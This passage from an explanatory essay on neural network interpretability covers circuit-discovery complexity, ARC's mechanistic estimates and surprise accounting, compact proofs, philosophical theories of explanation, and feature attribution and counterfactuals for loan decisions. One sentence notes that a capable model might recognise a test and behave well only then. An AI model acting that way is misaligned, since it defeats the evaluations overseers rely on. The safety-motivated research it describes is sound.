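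*The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) extends these results to many other searches and finds that most are also hard, even in networks with few layers. Finding a small circuit that matches the network on every possible input is harder still, because even checking a candidate can require considering all the inputs.

Adolfi and colleagues also identify a more modest search that is easy, which is to find a *quasi-minimal* circuit. Such a circuit works and contains at least one neuron known to be necessary, but it may also contain many unnecessary ones. One can be found by removing neurons one at a time until the output changes, then putting the last one back. They think popular automated methods find circuits of roughly this kind, which would explain why the results are often larger than necessary and fail on other inputs.

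These worst-case results rule out a method that is quick and correct for every network, but training is unlikely to produce a network built from party guests. Trained networks may have structure that makes the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it, because existing methods often disagree with one another or find unfaithful circuits. However, we would also expect these failures if the methods were simply poor. Nanda and colleagues did find a complete method inside the addition network, though that network was tiny.

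*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) presents a method for finding circuits. The computation it needs grows roughly with the square of the number of places it examines in the model. If P ≠ NP, no method that fast can find the smallest circuit in every network, but this one could still do well on the networks people care about. Even the smallest circuit may be little use to a person if it has thousands of neurons, as the one for arithmetic in Llama does.

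Simas (2026) shows in *Less Is Harder Than More* how much a model's structure can help. Simas asks whether a model's decisions would stay the same without one of its inputs. In general this is hard to confirm, because it requires ruling out every pair of cases that differ only in that input but need different decisions. Finding one such pair is enough to refute it.

Simas then examines a program that recognises handwritten digits from 16 blocks of an image, each with four possible values. That gives about 4.3 billion combinations, as many as the evenness program has inputs. The digit program is a decision tree, a branching series of questions. Each final branch gives one answer for a whole range of images, so Simas could compare branches instead of individual images. On 510 test images, 11 of the blocks were enough to reproduce every answer, but across all possible combinations the program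 needed 15. The explanation "it uses only these 11 blocks" would therefore be false, even though it fits all the test images.

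## How would we know that a network had been fully explained?

The explanation "it uses only these 11 blocks" fitted all 510 test images but was false, so agreement on a sample of inputs can't show that an explanation is complete. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that looks for ways to check whether AI systems are safe, proposes a stricter test. Someone who fully understands why a network does well should be able to work out from its weights how well it does. ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) presents a collection of networks for trying this test, with between 8 and 1,408 weights each. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights.

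### Estimating accuracy without running the network

People usually measure a network's accuracy by running it on many random inputs and counting the right answers, which they can do without knowing how it works. A *mechanistic estimate* is a figure deduced from the network's structure instead. A very crude estimate for a network that has to pick one of ten positions would be 10%, based only on the number of options. This explains nothing about a network that is right 95% of the time.

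ARC therefore grades mechanistic estimates, and one of its two tests compares them with sampling. For a network that is right 95% of the time, testing 10,000 random inputs typically gives an estimate within about 0.2 percentage points of its true accuracy, and halving that error takes four times as many inputs. A mechanistic estimate passes if it is at least as close with the same amount of computation. A single estimate could be close by luck, so ARC makes many versions of the network by adding noise to its weights, then averages the squared error over them. ARC conjectures that a method that can match sampling always exists, given suitable hints about the network.

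### Counting surprises

ARC's other test, *surprise accounting*, measures in bits how much an explanation leaves to coincidence:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The first term counts the things that happened to work out for no apparent reason. The second measures how unlikely the network's behaviour still seems to someone who knows the explanation. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) illustrates this with a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. The circuit has eight yes-or-no inputs and looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations.

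| Explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 256 bits | 256 bits |
| The last gate is an OR, which gives TRUE three times out of four | 1 bit | 106 bits | 107 bits |
| The last gate is an OR, and it joins two halves that always give opposite answers | 23 bits | 0 bits | 23 bits |

Of the 23 bits, one accounts for the last gate, 15 for how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond, and seven for every AND in one half being matched by an OR in the other. The circuit's designer chose one half at random and made the other its opposite, so there is probably no better explanation.

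ARC considers a trained network fully understood if the total is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network. The total resembles the length of a rule plus its exceptions, but it is less clearly defined than Kolmogorov complexity. For example, counting one bit for the OR gate assumes that the gate could only have been an AND or an OR, each equally likely, and a different assumption would give a different total.

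Under surprise accounting, a lookup table is a good enough explanation of a network that memorises facts if no other explanation has a lower total surprise. If the facts follow a pattern that the network uses, an explanation based on that pattern may have a lower total than the table.

### Ten weights and six regions

ARC has spent the most time on networks that find the position of the second-largest number in a list. These networks read the numbers one at a time and update a few neurons after each. A neuron outputs its total if the total is positive, and zero otherwise. After the last number, the network scores every position and picks the one with the highest score.

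The smallest of the three networks that ARC describes has two neurons and ten weights. It takes only two numbers as input, so identifying the second-largest means identifying the smaller one. It makes a mistake on about one in 13,000 pairs.

ARC built a version by hand in which every weight is 1 or −1. It makes no mistakes, and it only subtracts one number from the other and checks the sign. Given 3 and then 5, its neurons hold 3 and 0 after the first number, and 2 and 0 after the second. The 2 in the first neuron is how much the second number exceeds the first. If the first number were larger, the other neuron would hold the difference. The first position scores 2 and the second scores −2, so the network correctly picks the position of the 3.

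The trained network does this only approximately. To analyse it, ARC treated each pair of numbers x₀ and x₁ as a point on a plane. The plane divides into six wedges that meet at the origin, and within each wedge the difference between the two scores is

a₀x₀ − a₁x₁

where a₀ and a₁ are positive and differ from wedge to wedge. In four of the wedges, it is enough to check which of the two is larger to show that every answer is right. The diagonal where x₀ = x₁ runs through the other two, one where both numbers are positive and one where both are negative. Perfect accuracy there would require a₀ and a₁ to be exactly equal, but they differ by about 1 part in 2,048. The line where the network changes its answer is therefore slightly tilted from the diagonal, and the network is wrong about pairs that fall between the two lines. These make up about 1 in 2π × 2,048 pairs, or 1 in 13,000, which is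 very close to the measured error rate.

This estimate took a few calculations, while sampling would have needed tens of thousands of inputs to be as precise. For surprise accounting, ARC added up the checks.

| Check | Surprise |
|---|---|
| Whether each of the ten weights is positive or negative | 10 bits |
| Whether each of the four weights between neurons is larger or smaller than 1 in size | 4 bits |
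| Which of a₀ and a₁ is larger in four wedges | 4 bits |
| That a₀ and a₁ agree to 1 part in 2,048 in two wedges | 22 bits |
| Total | 40 bits |

The close agreement adds 11 bits per wedge because 2,048 is 2¹¹. The explanation leaves almost no further surprise, so the total stays at about 40 bits. ARC finds it plausible that training had to supply about that much information, since making a₀ and a₁ nearly equal probably required optimization. ARC therefore considers this network fully understood.

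The explanation is a list of cases, because ARC went through the wedges more or less one by one. ARC would not accept the same procedure as an explanation of a much deeper network, where the number of regions grows exponentially with depth. At 32 bits per weight, a network with 432 weights contains 13,824 bits. If checking each region took one bit, an explanation that covered 14,000 regions would be longer than the network. By this standard, a list of cases can be a full explanation, but only if it is short compared with the information training put into the network.

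### From 32 weights to 432

The next network has four neurons and 32 weights, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. A check of every region would already be too long to count as an explanation, but many parts of the network are approximately symmetrical, so one calculation can cover several regions. ARC's estimates roughly match sampling, and ARC thinks it more or less fully understands the network, though it is less sure than for the smallest one. It also used the analysis to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

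The third network has 16 neurons and 432 weights. It takes ten numbers as input and is right 95.3% of the time. It has too many regions to check, even using symmetries, so ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable role and found five.

| Neuron | What it holds, approximately |
|---|---|
| 2 | The largest number so far, leaving out the latest |
| 4 | How much the latest number raises that maximum |
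| 7 | How far the largest number so far exceeds the latest |
| 6 | The same as neuron 7, but ignoring the number just before the latest |
| 1 | The same as neuron 7, but ignoring the number two before the latest |

Neurons 6 and 1 each compute the maximum of the list with one number left out. Such maxima are useful for this task because the one that differs from the others is the second-largest number. In the list 3, 9, 7, leaving out the 3 or the 7 gives a maximum of 9, while leaving out the 9 gives 7. ARC built a network by hand that computes all ten of these maxima for a list of ten numbers, and it is right 99% of the time.

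The hand-built network needs 22 neurons, so the trained one, with 16, can't be a copy of it. Most of the other 11 neurons have many strong connections, and ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to hand-built ones. The descriptions in the table are approximate, and the errors matter more for the more complicated neurons. Most importantly, nobody could use these descriptions to estimate the network's accuracy adequately. ARC therefore calls its explanation incomplete, although it knows a method that does the task better than the network.

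Several readers worked on the problem. One comment under the post, *Okay, you successfully nerd-sniped me into interpreting the model :)*, gives a formula for the input that four of the neurons receive from the rest of the network. The formula uses the largest and second-largest numbers so far and the time since the largest appeared, and it accounts for 99.2% of the variation in that input. But the commenter had not looked at ten of the other neurons and called the result "far from a complete explanation by your standards".

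Another reader, Keane, found that disabling almost any neuron badly damaged the network's accuracy. The network also seemed to encode its answer differently depending on whether the largest number came before or after the second-largest. Someone replied by asking whether this analysis could be turned into an estimate of the accuracy, with the correlations deduced from the weights and not just observed. Keane then reduced the network's later steps to a different linear calculation for each ordered pair of positions that the two largest numbers can occupy. Ten positions give 90 such pairs, so this account too is partly a list of cases.

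Nobody seems to have published a finished explanation since ARC released the network in January 2026, though only a few people are known to have tried. Later that year, ARC still described producing good estimates for trained networks as challenging, "even for tiny models".

### Short proofs of accuracy

A related test is to turn an explanation into a mathematical proof that a network is right at least a certain share of the time. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. A computer can prove the exact accuracy by checking all 16.8 million possible lists, but a good explanation should make a much shorter proof possible.

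These transformers give more attention to larger numbers and copy the number that gets the most. Each increase of 1 in a number multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4. The researchers used different amounts of this knowledge in different proofs.

| Method of proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Check every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
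| Also treat all much smaller numbers alike | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second method relies on a theorem about transformers of this design. For the list 12, 7, 40, 25, the computer checks simpler lists. Each one keeps the largest number, 40, and the last one, 25, and fills the remaining places with numbers from the original list, using at most three different numbers in all. If the network gives the right answer for all of these, it must also give the right answer for the original list.

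The shortest proofs guarantee less because the explanation behind them ignores small irregularities in the weights. A proof has to allow for these irregularities combining in the most harmful way, and the error in that worst case can be orders of magnitude larger than the actual error. Among proofs of the same length, Gross and colleagues got better guarantees for networks that fitted the explanation more closely, which suggests that the guarantee reflects how faithful the explanation is.

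ARC funded this work but doubts that proofs will ever be practical for large networks. Unlike a proof, a mechanistic estimate can assume that small irregularities are random until someone finds a pattern in them. People reason the same way when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, which nobody has proved. For the transformers that pick the largest number, ARC's estimates were much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs' guarantees were. But an estimate can be wrong if the irregularities do have a pattern.

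Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used proofs to settle a disagreement about how certain networks work. The networks receive two ways of rearranging five objects and have to give the result of doing one after the other. Earlier researchers had published two different explanations of how they do this. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues proposed a third that combines them, and turned it into a proof that runs three times faster than checking all 14,400 pairs. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of the 100 networks they trained, but for about half, the accuracy it could guarantee was close to 0%. They examined these networks and found that many did not work the way they had proposed.

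Wu, Jaburi and colleagues could not get a useful guarantee for any network from the earlier explanations, even though one of those explanations had passed experiments in which researchers altered parts of the network. When they repeated the experiments on a network that the explanation could not fit, the results also supported the explanation. A strong guarantee is therefore better evidence for an explanation than experiments of this kind. A weak guarantee is less informative, because the explanation may be sound and the proof too pessimistic.

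The trigonometric explanation of the addition network also has a gap by this standard. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that the original researchers did not explain how the network's main layer produces the scores the method requires. Later researchers had filled the gap for a similar network by running every input, but the paper rejects this as an explanation because it doesn't compress anything.

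### Passing the tests without helping anyone

An explanation could pass all these tests and still be no help to a person, because they measure accuracy and economy, not whether anyone can follow the explanation. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs did not lead to "qualitatively novel insights".

ARC's best result comes from *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026), which studied networks with random weights, as every network has before training. The method estimates a network's average output without running the network. For each layer in turn, it works out the average of each neuron's output over all possible inputs, how much the outputs vary and how they vary together, using the figures from the layer before. Further terms correct for departures from a bell curve. On networks with four hidden layers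 of 256 neurons, the method was sometimes as accurate as sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation.

So the method can beat sampling on a network that has learned nothing. A random network has no strategy for anyone to discover, and a reader of the calculation would learn only what the network outputs on average. (Even this success is limited to fairly shallow networks. ARC later ran a contest on random networks with 32 layers, and jamesrahenry, one of the entrants, reports that formulas alone lost to carefully chosen samples.)

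The leave-one-out maxima, by contrast, fail ARC's tests as an explanation of the network with 432 weights, but a person can learn the method in a minute and use it on any list. Someone who wants to do the task would learn more from the method than from a perfect estimate of the network's accuracy.

ARC describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic" but "perhaps not as 'interpretability'", and says that it cares more about applications than about understanding for its own sake. The main application is estimating the probability of rare disasters. Sampling is almost useless for an event that happens once in a billion inputs, and a very capable model might recognise a test and behave well during it. In ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method sometimes estimated probabilities to within 30% even when they were a hundred times too small for comparable sampling to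 detect. If the method worked on trained models, engineers could use its estimates to decide whether a model was safe to release, even if nobody could say how the model worked.

An explanation built with limited computation can't cover everything a large model does. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, by a former ARC researcher, argues that a method needs a way to set how much effort goes to each part of a model's behaviour, and that nobody knows how to do this. The problem seems especially hard for a model that has stored millions of separate facts. Each fact improves the model's average performance only slightly, so leaving one unexplained would barely change the result of a test based on that average, even if it is the fact a user needs to check.

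## What makes an explanation satisfactory?

ARC's tests are only one standard for explanations, and people who agree on all the facts about a network can still disagree about whether anyone has explained it. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about what an explanation must contain, and their main theories differ on whether a list of cases counts as one.

### A table of loan defaults

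Suppose a bank records six facts about every borrower, such as age, income and number of missed payments, and sorts each fact into ten bands. That makes a million possible profiles. A table lists "repays" or "defaults" for each, and it has been right about every borrower so far, including new ones. Nobody has found a short rule that gives the same answers. The table lists "defaults" for one borrower, Ines, and she does default. The theories differ on what it takes to explain why.

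| Account | Main proponents | What an explanation of the default must do |
|---|---|---|
| General law | Carl Hempel, Paul Oppenheim | Derive it from a law and the facts of her case |
| Unification | Michael Friedman, Philip Kitcher | Derive it by a pattern of argument that also covers many other facts |
| Intervention | James Woodward | Show which changes to her circumstances would have changed the result |
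| Mechanism | Peter Machamer, Lindley Darden, Carl Craver | Describe the parts and activities that produced it |
| Answer to a question | Bas van Fraassen | Say why this happened and not some particular alternative, in terms relevant to whoever is asking |

The table comes close to meeting Hempel's account. Everyone with this profile defaults, Ines has this profile, and so she defaults. But a law has to be more than a true general statement. If Ines is the only borrower with her profile, "everyone with this profile defaults" adds nothing to the fact that she did. Her profile may also include irrelevant facts. Henry Kyburg raised a well-known objection to Hempel using the example of salt that someone casts a spell on and then puts in water. All salt under that spell dissolves, but the spell explains nothing. The bank can find some irrelevant facts by comparing rows. If the ten rows that differ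 only in age all have the same answer, age makes no difference for people like Ines, and the bank can leave it out of the description of her case, but it still doesn't have a law.

A list of cases fails the unification account almost by definition. Friedman held that science increases understanding by reducing the number of independent facts that people have to accept as given, and the table leaves a million of them. Its rows share a pattern of argument (find the profile, read off the answer), but that pattern unifies them no more than looking up a name unifies the entries in a telephone directory. Beisbart argues similarly in *Digging deeper with deep learning?* that all neural networks can be described as functions from inputs to outputs, but that this resemblance is too superficial to unify their predictions.

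A list can more easily count as an explanation on Woodward's account, which requires an explanation to show what would have happened if things had been different. A table with a million rows gives outcomes for many alternative circumstances, and might list "repays" for Ines if she moved up one income band, but it has only been accurate for people whose circumstances arose in the ordinary way. Suppose borrowers with savings accounts rarely default because careful people tend to open them. Opening an account for Ines would not make her careful, so the outcome listed for her new profile could well be wrong. A table compiled from experiments, in which the bank changed one circumstance at a time and recorded the result, would not have this problem. It could be just as long and irregular as the original and still explain each default in Woodward's sense.

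Much the same is true of mechanisms. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg et al., 2025) describes a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised to produce a phenomenon. For Ines, the mechanism might run from a lost job to unpaid rent to a second loan at a higher rate. The table contains only the profile and the result, but the bank could add a case history to every row. Only the accounts based on laws and unification require the cases to have something in common.

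On van Fraassen's account, whether the table explains anything depends on the question. If Ines asks why she defaulted when her brother, who had the same income and debt, didn't, a loan officer can compare their rows and point to her missed payments. But the officer can't use the table to answer her if she asks why missed payments matter.

### Explaining the model and explaining the world

Ines could also ask why the table lists her as a defaulter. This question is about the model, not lending, and the complete answer is that a program found her profile and read the entry. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that a similar answer exists for every neural network. Anyone with the weights can write down each step of the computation for a given input, which amounts to a formal proof that the network gives the resulting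 output. They call this the "straightforward explanation" and don't consider it a good one, because it is typically neither concise nor illuminating.

Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that people can use a model to understand the world without knowing much about how the model works. One example is Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregated housing, which has two kinds of coin on a board. A coin moves to the nearest empty square if more than 70% of its neighbours are of the other kind. By the time no coin needs to move, the board is segregated, although each coin would stay where it is with only 30% of its neighbours of its own kind. The result doesn't depend on the order of the moves or on whether the model is run on a computer or a real board. The model shows how segregation could arise from mild preferences. To explain segregation in an actual city,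 researchers also need evidence that such preferences made people move there. Sullivan calls a lack of such evidence *link uncertainty*.

Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One identifies skin cancer from photographs. Doctors already know a lot about how the appearance of a mole relates to melanoma, so the network can help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy.

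Deep Patient is a neural network that predicts diseases and learned from the medical records of over 700,000 people. It did surprisingly badly on diabetes without complications. Its makers suspected this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test did not help distinguish between patients. That suggests the network relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, which do not cause disease.

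The third network predicts sexual orientation from photographs on dating sites. Given five photographs each of a gay man and a straight man, it told them apart 91% of the time. Its makers took this as support for a theory about prenatal hormones, but the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which are unrelated to those hormones. The three networks are equally opaque but differ in how much they help people understand, so Sullivan concludes that link uncertainty is the main obstacle to understanding.

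The loan table supports part of this argument, since it isn't opaque at all and reading it still doesn't show why people default. But Sullivan makes an exception for models when people know only their inputs and outputs, and accepts that these models offer little understanding. Sullivan doesn't include neural networks in this exception, because their makers know how training works and can test which parts of an input matter. However, a lookup table contains only inputs and outputs, and a network that had memorised its cases would be in nearly the same position, however much its makers knew about the training.

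### Whether a model contains an explanation

Beisbart replies that a well-supported link is not enough either. There may be strong evidence that a model tracks correlations accurately, but correlations alone may explain nothing. The main example is a set of 32 networks from 2021 that forecast the weather across the whole globe. Their makers used almost no knowledge of how weather works, and the forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model. Beisbart writes out such a forecast as an argument:

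1. The measurements given to the network are correct.
2. Later weather depends on these measurements in the way the network's function specifies.
3. Therefore the forecast is correct.

A good forecasting record is a reason to accept the second premise. It doesn't show whether the premise contains a law, a cause or a mechanism. A conventional weather simulation may be just as hard to follow in detail, but its makers know it contains laws because they built in the equations of fluid motion, which also apply to many other fluids.

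According to Beisbart, to understand why something happened, a person needs an explanation that is at least roughly correct, good reasons to accept it, and the ability to reason with it, for example to work out what would have happened in slightly different conditions. Scientists who have only trained and run a network have no explanation to accept or reason with, even if the network contains one. A loan officer who had used the table for years might anticipate many of its answers. Beisbart would probably count this as some understanding of lending, but not as understanding why any particular borrower defaults.

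Beisbart allows that a network may contain an explanation. In 2023 researchers recovered Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on the orbits of the solar system. But they had built two of Newton's laws of motion into the network, so Beisbart calls the result "explanation in, explanation out". The model that Vafa and colleagues trained on simulated orbits had neither of these laws built in, and it did not learn the law of gravitation.

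A pure list of cases leaves no such uncertainty, because anyone who knows that the model is a list also knows that it contains no general law. Such a list can still help people find causes. Beisbart describes a model of global temperature that researchers ran with and without the effect of human emissions. It reproduced the observed warming only when they included emissions, which suggests that emissions are at least part of the cause. The bank could likewise vary Ines's profile one fact at a time. This method goes wrong if a change in one factor usually accompanies a change in some unrecorded cause, as with the savings accounts. Ruling that out requires already knowing a good deal about the explanation.

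### Structure that the cases share

Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that a good explanation of a network should expose the structure the network has learned, meaning whatever lets it handle new inputs. They equate structure with compressibility. For example, an equation and the starting conditions can reproduce a long table of an idealised pendulum's positions over an hour. However, a compression can fail to explain, since a zip file is no easier to understand than the original. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also require an explanation to match the network's internal activity at each layer, not only its outputs.

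Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect that an explanation people can understand will be fairly short, and that its length should not depend on the number of input examples. The loan table fails this requirement because every new profile adds a row. They acknowledge that models may have memorised some answers or may rely on collections of faulty heuristics, and that an account of these need not be an interesting explanation of how the model generalises. For English spelling, their approach would favour an explanation that covered the sound-based rules and left out "one", "acre" and "iron".

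This is a sensible aim for researchers who want to know what a network has discovered. For a model whose cases share very little, it implies that there is very little to explain. That conclusion follows from how they describe a good explanation, and other standards lead to different conclusions. Under ARC's surprise accounting, a list is acceptable if nothing shorter accounts for the network. A list of experimental results would also be acceptable under Woodward's account.

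Ayonrinde and Jaburi also propose a conjecture they call explanatory optimism. Its strong form is that people could understand everything important about how such a system behaves, given enough time and good enough explanations. They offer no argument for it, but they think that attempts to explain networks would face insurmountable obstacles if even a weaker version were false. The conjecture covers only systems that contain "implicit explanatory knowledge", so a model that had only memorised a million loans would not refute it. It could also be true even if much of what a language model stores were a list of facts.

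In a companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi assess four current methods for explaining networks and find that simplicity, unification and general principles are often neglected. Researchers are unlikely to find unifying principles with methods that aren't designed to search for them.

### Two correct explanations of one network

When a network does follow a rule, more than one account of the rule may be correct. *Paper Spotlight* gives an example in which a small network outputs 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Neuron A copies the first input, neuron B copies the second, and neuron C is active only if both inputs are 1. The output is 1 if A + B − 2C is greater than a half. Two students, Alice and Bob, try to explain how the network works.

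| Inputs | A, B, C | Alice: A − C | Alice: B − C | Bob: 1 − C | Bob: A + B − C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Alice's two signals mean "only the first input is 1" and "only the second input is 1", and the output is 1 if *either* is true. Bob's mean "the inputs are not both 1" and "at least one input is 1", and the output is 1 if *both* are true. So Alice thinks the last neuron computes OR and Bob thinks it computes AND. Neither has made a mistake, because they have only grouped the terms of the same sum differently. Giving the sum without grouping its terms avoids choosing between their interpretations, but it is less help to someone who wants to know the idea behind the network.

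Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted the explanations of a network with two layers of three neurons, trained on this task. They tried every possible circuit and found 85 that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. The neurons in each circuit could be interpreted as logical steps in 535.8 ways on average, which makes 45,543 explanations. They also worked in the opposite direction. They started from two candidate methods and looked for neurons whose activity, when altered, had the effects each method required. Both methods fitted perfectly, with 159 matches in all.

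The median number of explanations found by the circuit search rose from 38 in networks with two neurons per layer to 910,000 in networks with five, and no network had exactly one. Choosing the smallest circuit did not narrow these to a single explanation.

These totals make the disagreement look somewhat larger than it is, because Méloux and colleagues also count two explanations as incompatible if they place the same method in different neurons. The task has only four distinct inputs, apart from a little random noise, so there are few inputs on which an explanation could fail. Networks trained on several such tasks at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four tasks. Larger networks may still have the same problem. In one that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 working circuits.

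This evidence challenges Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view that each network has a single true explanation. They argue that an explanation that predicts a network's activity at every layer is very unlikely to be wrong. Méloux and colleagues found many different explanations that each matched the activity of the neurons it covered. Their tests didn't require an explanation to account for the other neurons, so a stricter test might leave fewer candidates.

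Williams and colleagues see no need to choose a single correct way of dividing up a network, just as biologists study organs, cells and molecules without any of these levels being the only correct one. They would judge a division by how well it serves a purpose, such as controlling the output or detecting deception. By that standard, Alice's and Bob's accounts may both be satisfactory. Everyone can at least agree on the table of the network's four inputs and outputs, but only because the table leaves out how the network computes the outputs from the inputs.

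### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity seemed related to the photographs. The researchers had deliberately not corrected for the number of places they tested. At the usual 5% threshold, a thousand unrelated measurements will produce about 50 apparent findings by chance.

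*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) warns that many methods for explaining networks produce similar results. In one test, researchers gave 300 sentences from film reviews to a version of BERT with entirely random weights. This network had learned nothing, but a simple classifier trained on its internal activity could still tell favourable sentences from unfavourable ones with some success, because even a random network passes on some of the information in the words. A researcher who didn't know the weights were random might have reported that the network understood sentiment.

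Correcting for the number of tests removes some false findings, but it doesn't help when several explanations fit equally well, which is the deeper problem according to the paper. Sometimes the data are too limited to decide between them. In other cases, a network has several pathways that can each produce the behaviour, so switching off one that was in use may change nothing.

The paper recommends applying the same method to comparison networks, such as copies with random weights. If luck were the only factor, a trained network would give a stronger result than all of 20 random copies about 1 time in 21. The paper also suggests comparisons with shuffled labels, which seem especially suitable for a model that may be a list of cases. Researchers could train a copy of a loan model on the same borrowers with randomly reassigned outcomes, so that the copy could only memorise the outcomes. If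 a method found an equally convincing "rule" in the copy, its rule for the original model would be no evidence of a real pattern.

### Knowledge without general rules

Most of these standards treat the lack of a general rule as a defect, but David Weinberger, an American writer on technology and knowledge, doubts that it is one. He takes the success of machine learning as a sign that the world may consist of particulars too numerous and interdependent for rules to capture. In his view, people value general rules partly because human minds can't handle so much detail, and a model that can handle it may be right without any rule.

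The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends a related position in ethics, called moral particularism. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to that person, but perhaps not if the person stole it from a library. Dancy argues that reasons can generally change their force in this way from one case to another, so good moral judgement doesn't depend on principles. People can still explain a judgement by pointing to the features that matter in that case. A loan officer could likewise give Ines's missed payments as the reason for her result, even if missed payments made no difference for borrowers with other profiles. (Whether this would satisfy a legal duty to give reasons is a separate question.)

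Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith objected to particularism that people learn a word like "right" from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases, which they could not do if right acts had nothing in common. The same objection applies to any network that succeeds with borrowers it has not seen. Even Yetman's toy translator, which handled "kitty" by finding "kitten", needed a way to decide which stored words were close. If it had compared words only by length, it might have matched "kitty" with "table".

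A particularist can accept that the cases share something and still deny that anyone can state it briefly. Garcia and colleagues showed that any MLP is equivalent to a memory, but that memory depends on a measure of similarity that may be as hard to understand as the network itself. If the bank tells Ines that she resembles 40 earlier borrowers who defaulted, she can't judge the comparison until she knows how she resembles them and why that matters for repaying a loan.

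## Can one decision be explained without explaining the whole model?

An applicant who has been refused mainly wants to know why their own application was refused. A *local explanation* explains one output, or the model's behaviour on a small neighbourhood of inputs, without explaining the rest of the model. For a lookup table, it only has to identify one entry.

Suppose a bank scores every applicant with the same kind of table as before, with six facts in ten bands each, and lends to anyone who scores at least 50. Omar has three credit accounts, scores 46 and is refused. This is the part of the table around his entry, with four of his six facts held fixed.

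| | 2 accounts | 3 accounts | 4 accounts | 5 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omar's income band | 54 | **46** | 45 | 53 |
| One band higher | 56 | 48 | 47 | 55 |

Each further income band adds another 2 points. The dip in the middle could reflect something real about borrowers or be an accident of the bank's records.

### The weight of each fact

*Feature attribution* gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the output. LIME, a widely used method published in 2016, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, runs the model on them and fits a straight-line formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. A crude version for Omar compares the scores for two and four accounts. The score falls from 54 to 45, or 4.5 points per account, while a higher income band adds 2 points. Omar would learn that his accounts lower his score and affect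 it more than his income does.

SHAP, published a year later, starts from a comparison applicant instead. It replaces that applicant's facts with Omar's, one at a time, and credits each fact with the resulting change in the score. Since the order can affect these changes, it averages them over all possible orders.

The answer depends heavily on who Omar is compared with. A typical approved applicant might have two accounts and an income one band above Omar's, and score 56. Compared with them, Omar loses 8 points for his accounts and 2 for his income. But if the average applicant has four accounts and the same higher income, and scores 47, Omar gains a point for his accounts and loses 2 for his income. Both calculations correctly give Omar's score of 46, but his accounts count against him only in the first.

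The choice of comparison determines which question an explanation answers. *Explanatory Paradigms in Neural Networks* (AlRegib and Prabhushankar, 2022) gives the example of a network that recognises a picture of a spoonbill. An explanation of "why a spoonbill?" might highlight the bird's round pink body, which a flamingo also has. An explanation of "why a spoonbill rather than a flamingo?" has to point to the neck, which lacks a flamingo's S-shape. The bank should at least tell Omar which comparison it used.

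Feature attribution is also unreliable for predicting how a decision would change if a fact changed. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2024) that, for sufficiently flexible models, methods such as SHAP can be no better than random guessing at such predictions. They point out that anyone with a specific question about the model can often do better by running it on the changed inputs.

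### The smallest change that would have helped

A *counterfactual explanation* does exactly that. It looks for the applicant x′ closest to Omar, x, whom the model would have approved:

minimise distance(x, x′), subject to score(x′) ≥ 50

Omar would have got the loan with two accounts instead of three. That explanation is much more useful to him than a list of weights, and it is completely faithful to the table.

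The bank can quickly check every way to change exactly one of his six facts, because each fact has nine other bands, which makes only 54 changes. Two of the changes in the table would also work. He could have five accounts, or move up two income bands, which would bring him to exactly 50. Which change is smallest depends on how the bank compares an account with an amount of income, and someone who can easily close an account may not be able to get a raise.

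A counterfactual is so easy to find that finding one is no evidence of a pattern. If a table of decisions were filled in at random, with one profile in ten approved, the chance that all 54 profiles differing from a refused applicant's in one fact were also refused would be 0.9⁵⁴, or about 0.3%. So 99.7% of refused applicants could receive a short, true explanation of the form "you would have been approved if this one fact had been different", even though the table has no pattern.

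Omar could also mistake the explanation for advice about borrowing. Closing a credit account might not make him any likelier to repay, just as opening a savings account might not make Ines any likelier to. Closing the account may not even get him the loan if the bank updates the table before he applies again.

### Similar cases and influential cases

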